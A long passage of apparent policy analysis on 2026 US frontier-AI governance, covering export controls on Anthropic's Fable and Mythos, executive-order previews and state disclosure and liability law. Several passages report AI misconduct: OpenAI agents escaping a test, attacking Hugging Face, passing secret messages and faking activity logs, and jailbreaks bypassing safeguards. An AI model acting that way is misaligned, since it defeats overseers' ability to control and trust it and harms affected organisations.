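BIS's guidance is a serious obstacle to controlling all use. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued opinions that giving a foreigner remote access to software in the cloud was not an export as long as the software itself was not transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016 BIS added that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The House of Representatives seemed to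 accept that BIS lacked the power to control remote access, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to it. The bill was still pending when the order ended. Legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has, but BIS had told industry for years that remote access was not an export.

The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, the version that machines run. A foreign employee in Texas may therefore run a program whose source code they may not see. Someone using Fable has even less access, because the program runs on another company's computers.

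Commerce could reply that users can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that experts can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat object code as a release. The comparison is not exact, because distillation has become common, while people only occasionally reconstruct source code. But because distillation takes so many questions, the risk would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on all questions.

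Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that explains how to carry out such an attack might therefore count as technology, and the user plainly receives it. *Harvard Law Review* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone build. Most of Fable's answers also had nothing to do with hacking. To ban all of them as a precaution, the government would have to show that the filters couldn't block the dangerous ones, so the legal argument also depends on the dispute over Amazon's report.

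Anthropic had a possible defence in § 734.7, which exempts software already widely available to the public, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. However, this defence seems to conflict with the argument about cloud services. If letting people query a model doesn't release it, it is hard to see how letting many people query it publishes it. A lawyer can make both arguments, but a judge would probably accept at most one.

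The order's geographical reach was also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter covered Canada and Britain. Commerce could argue that an account in Toronto might secretly serve a user in Beijing. That risk is real, but the same reasoning would let BIS use a rule about a few hostile states to control almost any online service anywhere. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but called a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

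On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that § 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't necessarily go through the same process. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement with fewer checks than it applies when granting a licence.

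### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It was negotiating to get its models back and had recently filed to go public. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Claude. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada.

Legion filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

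This was a more conventional claim than the November suit to halt frontier development, because Legion could point to a particular order and to work that its staff could no longer do. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. Legion would have had to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable.

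Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never decided whether hosted access is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument again. A short order is hard to test in court because it may end before a judge rules. Plaintiffs would have more time if the order lasted longer, but the developer might lose its customers in the meantime.

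### Other federal powers

The government could have tried other laws, none of which clearly covers a hosted American model.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department already uses the Act to bar companies from supplying certain cloud services to Russia, so it covers online services more clearly than export law does. But an amendment to the Act protects "informational materials" such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers might qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A related order from 2019 lets officials restrict foreign technology that threatens American networks, but it covers products coming into the country.

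The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models, in an order that President Trump cancelled in January 2025. The Act is mainly a way to make companies supply something. An administration might try to reserve all of a model's computing capacity for the military, leaving none for the public, but a court could easily see that as a disguised ban. Congress must also renew the Act's main powers periodically.

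The Communications Act, an older and blunter law, allows the government to close facilities for communication by wire, but only if the president proclaims a state or threat of war. It is an open question whether a data centre running an AI model counts as such a facility.

BIS could also write a proper rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a control-list category for newly sensitive items that officials have not yet decided how to classify. BIS would have to publish the entry, so every developer could read what it covered, and the entry would lapse after a year unless BIS extended it. This would settle which models needed a licence, but not whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model.

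### What officials gained from speed, and what it cost

The American order took effect faster than any of the European procedures normally allow. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, and under five hours between the letter and the shutdown. If Fable had been giving criminals the means to attack hospitals or banks, those hours would have mattered. Secrecy also has a purpose, since publishing the details of a bypass could teach others to use it.

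The quick decision also left little time to check the allegation. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. Unless officials had started before Amazon called, those tests took less than 24 hours. Anthropic says it did not get enough detail beforehand to point out a mistake.

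The government never published a standard for what makes a jailbreak serious enough to justify a shutdown. Anthropic suspects that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and it argued that applying the same test across the industry would halt all new frontier releases. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. Rivals therefore knew that a bar existed but not where it was. OpenAI soon agreed to the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Kessler later said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in that month's executive order. Vagueness is useful to an official who wants cooperation, because developers will be more cautious if they don't know the limit.

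Because the government gave no reasons, it was also impossible to rule out a worse motive. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called this version arbitrary and noted that outsiders couldn't tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. A published test would have protected the government as well as Anthropic, because officials could have shown that Fable failed it.

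Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the dispute. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, so the order interrupted some of the testing that might have shown how dangerous they were. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a reason not to rely on a single supplier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Foreign customers who take that advice may choose Chinese models they can download and run themselves, which Washington has much less power to control.

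Officials could have acted just as quickly under a rule that made them justify the order afterwards. A temporary restraining order that a federal judge grants without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", but with a similar limit it would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had shown its evidence about Fable to someone independent.

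## Government previews and waiting periods before release

When the Commerce Department acted against Fable and Mythos in June, people were already using them. Officials who see a model before its launch can raise a problem before anyone depends on it. A waiting period guarantees them time to do this without requiring their approval for the launch. American merger law has worked this way since the 1970s, but the US government's current previews of AI models are much less formal.

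### How merger review works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days, or 15 for some cash purchases. In 2026 this generally applies to deals worth at least about $134 million. One of the two agencies reads the filing, which includes internal documents about competitors and markets, and may call customers and rivals. If the agency doesn't act, the companies may complete the deal when the waiting period ends.

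An agency with doubts can send a "second request" for far more documents and data before the 30 days run out. This usually stops the companies from merging until 30 days after they have substantially complied. Suppose two companies file on 1 March, receive a second request on 31 March and finish answering it on 31 July. The agency then has until 30 August to go to court, and only an injunction can keep the deal from closing after that.

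The default favours the companies because most mergers do little harm. The agencies receive roughly 2,000 notifications in a typical year and send second requests for only a few per cent of them. If every deal needed approval, the harmless ones would have to wait for it. But a harmful merger can go through because busy staff overlooked it. The agencies can still sue later, but winning is harder once the companies have combined. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued over the purchase in 2020 and lost in 2025.

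Companies that merge before the waiting period ends can be fined more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over parts of the target's business during the wait. These sums are small for a big company. Ignoring a full 30-day wait would cost about $1.6 million, which an AI developer might gladly pay to launch ahead of a rival. Merging companies mostly wait because the agency reviewing the merger can also ask a court to block it or break it up.

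A similar law for AI would need a duty to notify, a fixed waiting period, a way to extend that period when tests turn up something worrying, and an official who can go to court when it ends. The June 2026 executive order contains none of these.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The White House had considered going further. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, citing the New York Times, that the administration was weighing a formal government role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first, without the power to block them. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* cited reports that officials might demand access three months before public release. According to Axios, the order stalled for weeks amid infighting over how strict and how mandatory the programme should be.

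President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets that definition, after consulting other officials. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

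The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public gets no chance to comment on the secret criteria. But secrecy makes the test harder to cheat on. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that AI companies might "game" any benchmarks the government used.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

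- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early

The early partners are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order says officials should help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. If defenders can fix weaknesses in their systems first, criminals who get the same model later will have fewer to exploit. A head start helps less against dangers that defenders can't fix within weeks. A software company can often patch a flaw in a month, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer.

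Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Fable and Mythos.

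### What the thirty days run to

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public launch. Many reports do not make this clear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) described government access "up to 30 days before release". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* mentioned only the release to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, both give the correct endpoint.

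Suppose Larch, the invented company, plans to give a covered model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April. Under the order, the government could get access from 30 January, 30 days before the banks. If the order counted the 30 days back from the public launch instead, government access would start on 2 March, a day after the banks got the model, and the government would lose the exclusive first look that the order offers.

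Thirty days is also a maximum. The order sets no minimum for either stage, so Larch could give the government three days and the banks a week without departing from it. Officials don't have to give an answer by the thirtieth day, and section 3 gives them no power to object. The section therefore creates a period of access but no waiting period in the legal sense.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to comply within days of the order. By then it was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that these previews went on for about a month before the launch, and that Sam Altman met White House officials in early June. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not such severe restrictions.

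The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for the launch to be limited. On 24 June, two days before the launch, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The source said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

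OpenAI described a somewhat less alarming model, better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

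About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios reported that the government had approved them, and Altman had told staff in a memo that it was approving access customer by customer. The difference matters because officials who are only told the names have no veto. Altman's memo is the better evidence, since he had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own employees, while OpenAI was in the middle of negotiations and had good reason to word its public statement tactfully.

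The Commerce Department then cleared the model for wide release, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). The public launch came 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

The month of private access before the preview was close to what the order describes, but the 13 days before the public launch did not fit that description. Section 3 contains nothing about holding back a public release while officials do more testing, and the framework was still unfinished.

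### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House would not publish the framework itself, though it isn't classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and officials invited companies to a meeting the next day. Axios reported that Nvidia staff had also taken part in meetings on the framework.

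The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

The good reasons for hiding a hacking test don't explain why the procedure has to be secret. A developer needs to know whom to contact, how long testing usually takes and how to dispute a result. The three companies that reviewed the draft presumably know at least some of this, but a start-up with a powerful new model may not. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

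It is also unclear who chooses the trusted partners. The order has developers and the government choose them together. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software weaknesses that the order called for. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited a person familiar with the matter who said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked their own partners for their most capable hacking models. Whoever controls the list can use it to favour some companies, since a bank left off the list has to wait while its competitors test their defences.

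### What a government tester can do with a bad result

Governments were testing unreleased models well before the order. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily given it early access to their models. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements covered access to major new models before and after release but did not make the results public. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar testing in May 2026. Officials were not blocking releases at that point.

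A tester who finds a problem can tell the developer, who may fix it. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to fix flaws like these, and can do so without giving up any of the product's abilities.

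Acting on a government preview is harder when the fault it finds has no quick fix. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In most of the American tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, and the institutes published their findings about a month later. The decision may well have been reasonable, since the model was much weaker than today's, but neither institute could have stopped the launch.

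A tester can also take a bad result to someone with more power. The British institute can warn ministers, but Britain has no specific law for stopping a dangerous model. CAISI has no more legal authority over a launch than the British institute, but it belongs to the same department as the export-control officials who acted against Anthropic, and Lutnick can act on its findings. Fable stayed offline in June after CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first repairs inadequate.

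This gives CAISI's findings weight, but it could make developers more reluctant to cooperate. A company that expects a bad result to prevent a launch has a reason to share less, or to share later, unless it thinks that not taking part would look worse. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly or the review was too short to find the risks. A legal duty to submit models would address the first problem but not the other two.

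### Who gets to test first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

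The request fits the sequence in the executive order if the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners". But the institute also tests models. If it has to wait until the Americans have finished, a second group of experts who might notice what the first group missed will have less time before launch, or none. If both groups tested at once, the US government would lose its exclusive access, but the review would take no longer and would probably find more.

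The administration soon reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Neither the September request nor its withdrawal involved a published rule, so another official could make the same request about the next model.

### Is this licensing in practice?

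The administration denies that it licenses models. According to Quartz (2026), a White House official said in July that the administration did not approve private companies' releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The text of the order supports this, and nobody has pointed to a rule that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

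Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, says the government now sets the standards, decides who gets a model early and decides when the public gets it. No single step amounts to a licence, but together they have the same effect, and they are backed by the threat of the treatment Anthropic received. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but worries that the current system is secret. Officials could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

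The Cato Institute also sees a "licensing system in disguise", but focuses more on the penalty for refusing. It expects the government to use export controls, a supply-chain designation or any other available power to retaliate against companies that won't submit to its tests. Cato is also more sceptical than Conner of government vetting in general, and complains that in this version no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

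The kinds of lever differ in what happens if officials do nothing and what happens if the developer refuses. These differences help show where the two sides disagree.

| Arrangement | If officials do nothing | If the company goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review | The deal may close when the wait ends | Daily fines, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Executive Order 14409 as written | The release goes ahead | The release is lawful |
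| The GPT-5.6 preview in practice | The model probably stays in preview | The release is lawful, but an export order may follow |
| A licence required by statute | The release never becomes lawful | The release is unlawful |

The administration's account fits the second row, while its critics' account fits the third. On the first question, the preview looked like a licence. Officials had no deadline, and OpenAI waited for their clearance, although the company said officials supported a wide launch unless the extra tests raised concerns. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have kept waiting. Axios reported that Altman hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks" after the preview, and the release came at roughly that time.

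The preview differed from a licence because the penalty for not cooperating was uncertain. The preview delayed OpenAI's public launch by 13 days, while the export order against Anthropic kept Fable offline for 19. In hindsight, and judged by days lost alone, OpenAI was better off cooperating if it put the chance of a similar order above 13/19, or about 68%. If a day of shutdown does twice as much damage as a day of delay, because it cuts off paying customers, the threshold falls to about 34%. On 26 June, Fable had been offline for two weeks and nobody knew when it would return. A company that feared a two-month shutdown would have had reason to cooperate if it put the chance of an order above about 22%, even if it considered a day of shutdown no worse than a day of delay.

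Conner and Cato are probably right about GPT-5.6, at least in that a sensible company in OpenAI's position would have treated the request as a condition of launching. It is less clear that the system they describe will last. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards that everyone has to meet, which could happen here without any further threats. But in June the pressure to accept the preview came largely from an export power whose legal basis is doubtful. If a court ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, a developer could refuse the next request at much less risk. If Congress confirmed the power, officials could delay a launch simply by asking. OpenAI has proposed mandatory testing with a deadline, so a developer would at least know how long it had to wait.

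## Disclosure laws, liability and government purchasing

The officials who asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 could have fallen back on export controls. Disclosure laws, lawsuits for damages and pressure from large customers usually lack such strong backing, though they can make a launch expensive or embarrassing.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its heaviest requirements on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model above the law's compute threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or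 seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully say that none did. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

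The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer can rewrite that framework. Under the text AGORA reproduces, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. A company could arguably loosen a limit, release the model the next day and publish its justification weeks later.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't request these reports and will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

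The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
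| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White). That office could tighten the requirements without new legislation. Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor may catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a yearly audit isn't tied to any launch and could come months too late to affect a particular model's release.

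Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid their laws by staying out of those states. Congress could still override those laws, and some pending federal bills would.

### The bans that lawmakers gave up

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was considerably stronger. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and of every copy and derivative it controlled. The developer, not the state, would have controlled this "kill switch", as press reports called it, and it would not have affected copies of the weights on other people's computers.

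A less famous clause of SB 1047 would have mattered more for releases. It would have prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. For violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the bill allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the first fine could have reached $50 million.

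The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act dropped the ban. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

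Either ban would have let a state seek a hard stop through the courts. Hochul's objection has some force, because a judge asked to block a launch would have lacked reliable tests, which is also a problem for licensing proposals. But courts are familiar with the idea of "unreasonable risk". Juries in negligence cases decide whether someone took one, though usually after the harm has occurred.

Newsom also justified his veto of SB 1047 by writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still focused on large models but left out SB 1047's ban, shutdown requirement and audits. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, amendments to SB 53 lowered its maximum fine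 from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

### The first year of SB 53

That last amendment mattered soon afterward, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

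Under the law, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as a critical incident if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the state could have argued that OpenAI had to report the attack. It would still have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk, and its officials evidently didn't think they could.

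The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law in February. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was "confident in our compliance". The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but it sought penalties under the state's older consumer law.

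Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle that, since it is mainly a guide to putting the law into practice. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with the state trusting companies to design their own safety practices and then checking their claims. It concludes that California needs to improve its capacity for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That is a demanding standard for SB 53, since the year's most important incident went unreported under it.

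OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now agrees that SB 53 is too narrow. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two bills that have not become law. AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27 would limit how fast developers could advance.

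### A fine worth forty minutes of revenue

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The largest SB 53 fine for one violation would have equaled about 40 minutes of that revenue. The European Commission's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would have been $390 million. California could allege several violations at once, but it would need hundreds to reach a sum that might change a launch decision.

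Defenders of disclosure reply that the fine was never meant to be the main pressure on companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Once a company publishes a framework, others can hold the company to it. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had written down what it would do. In a negligence case, a lawyer can ask why a company ignored its own precautions, and investors can bring claims against a publicly traded company that misled them about its safety. SB 53 separately forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

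Staff may matter even more, because they know things that published reports leave out. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel whose reports normally reach the directors every quarter. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who sees the company break SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law covers reports of lawbreaking, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal release.

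The events of 2026 support the defenders only in part. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced investigations, a lawsuit and weeks of bad publicity, all of which probably worried it more than a $1 million fine. Alabama's investigation used consumer protection law. A group of states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But Hugging Face had made the breach public, and OpenAI had then admitted its part without any disclosure law requiring it to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted, fairly accurately, that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

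### When damages deter a risky release

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator is watching. Suppose that Larch, the invented company, can launch a model now or spend two more months making it safer. Launching now earns an extra $200 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which the extra work would prevent. The expected harm is

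1% × $50 billion = $500 million

If Larch would have to pay for all of it, waiting is the better choice.

Now suppose that Larch's assets are worth only $5 billion. It can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, and it launches. The threat of damages would change its decision only if it had at least $20 billion to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive where the possible harm is largest, and it works less well on a start-up than on Google.

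Damages also deter less when victims can't show who harmed them. If Larch could pay in full but victims had only a 30% chance of proving that its model was responsible, its expected payment would fall to $150 million and it would again choose to launch. Proof may be hard to find because a criminal might have used several models, or run downloaded weights on a private computer that kept no records. Even with good records, a court may decide that the criminal's choice, not the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm.

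Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by making companies buy insurance. American nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. An insurer that has to pay for an accident will want to inspect the reactor. An AI insurer might likewise refuse to cover a launch until it had seen the test results. If the law required companies to have insurance before a launch, this would be close to a private gate.

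Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a company had risked a catastrophe too big to compensate. The company would pay while it still existed and could change its behaviour. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, because a serious failure of control caused only modest damage. However, a court would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen, and the same calculation makes it very hard to justify an injunction against frontier development.

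### What courts and insurers have done

The most important early case concerned an entertainment chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and allowed her to claim that the app was a defectively designed product. The company settled that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI.

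Legislators have removed some possible defences. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A company whose agents break into a hospital's computers can still deny that it was careless, but it can't blame the agents. In the EU, a revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and injured people won't have to prove that the maker was at fault. It doesn't cover a business's losses, so it would do little for a bank robbed by hackers.

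The largest payment so far was for copyright infringement, not harm from a dangerous model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, which is 1,500 times the largest fine SB 53 allows. Neither problem in the Larch example arose, because Anthropic could afford the settlement and the authors could point to particular files. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would rarely have such clear evidence.

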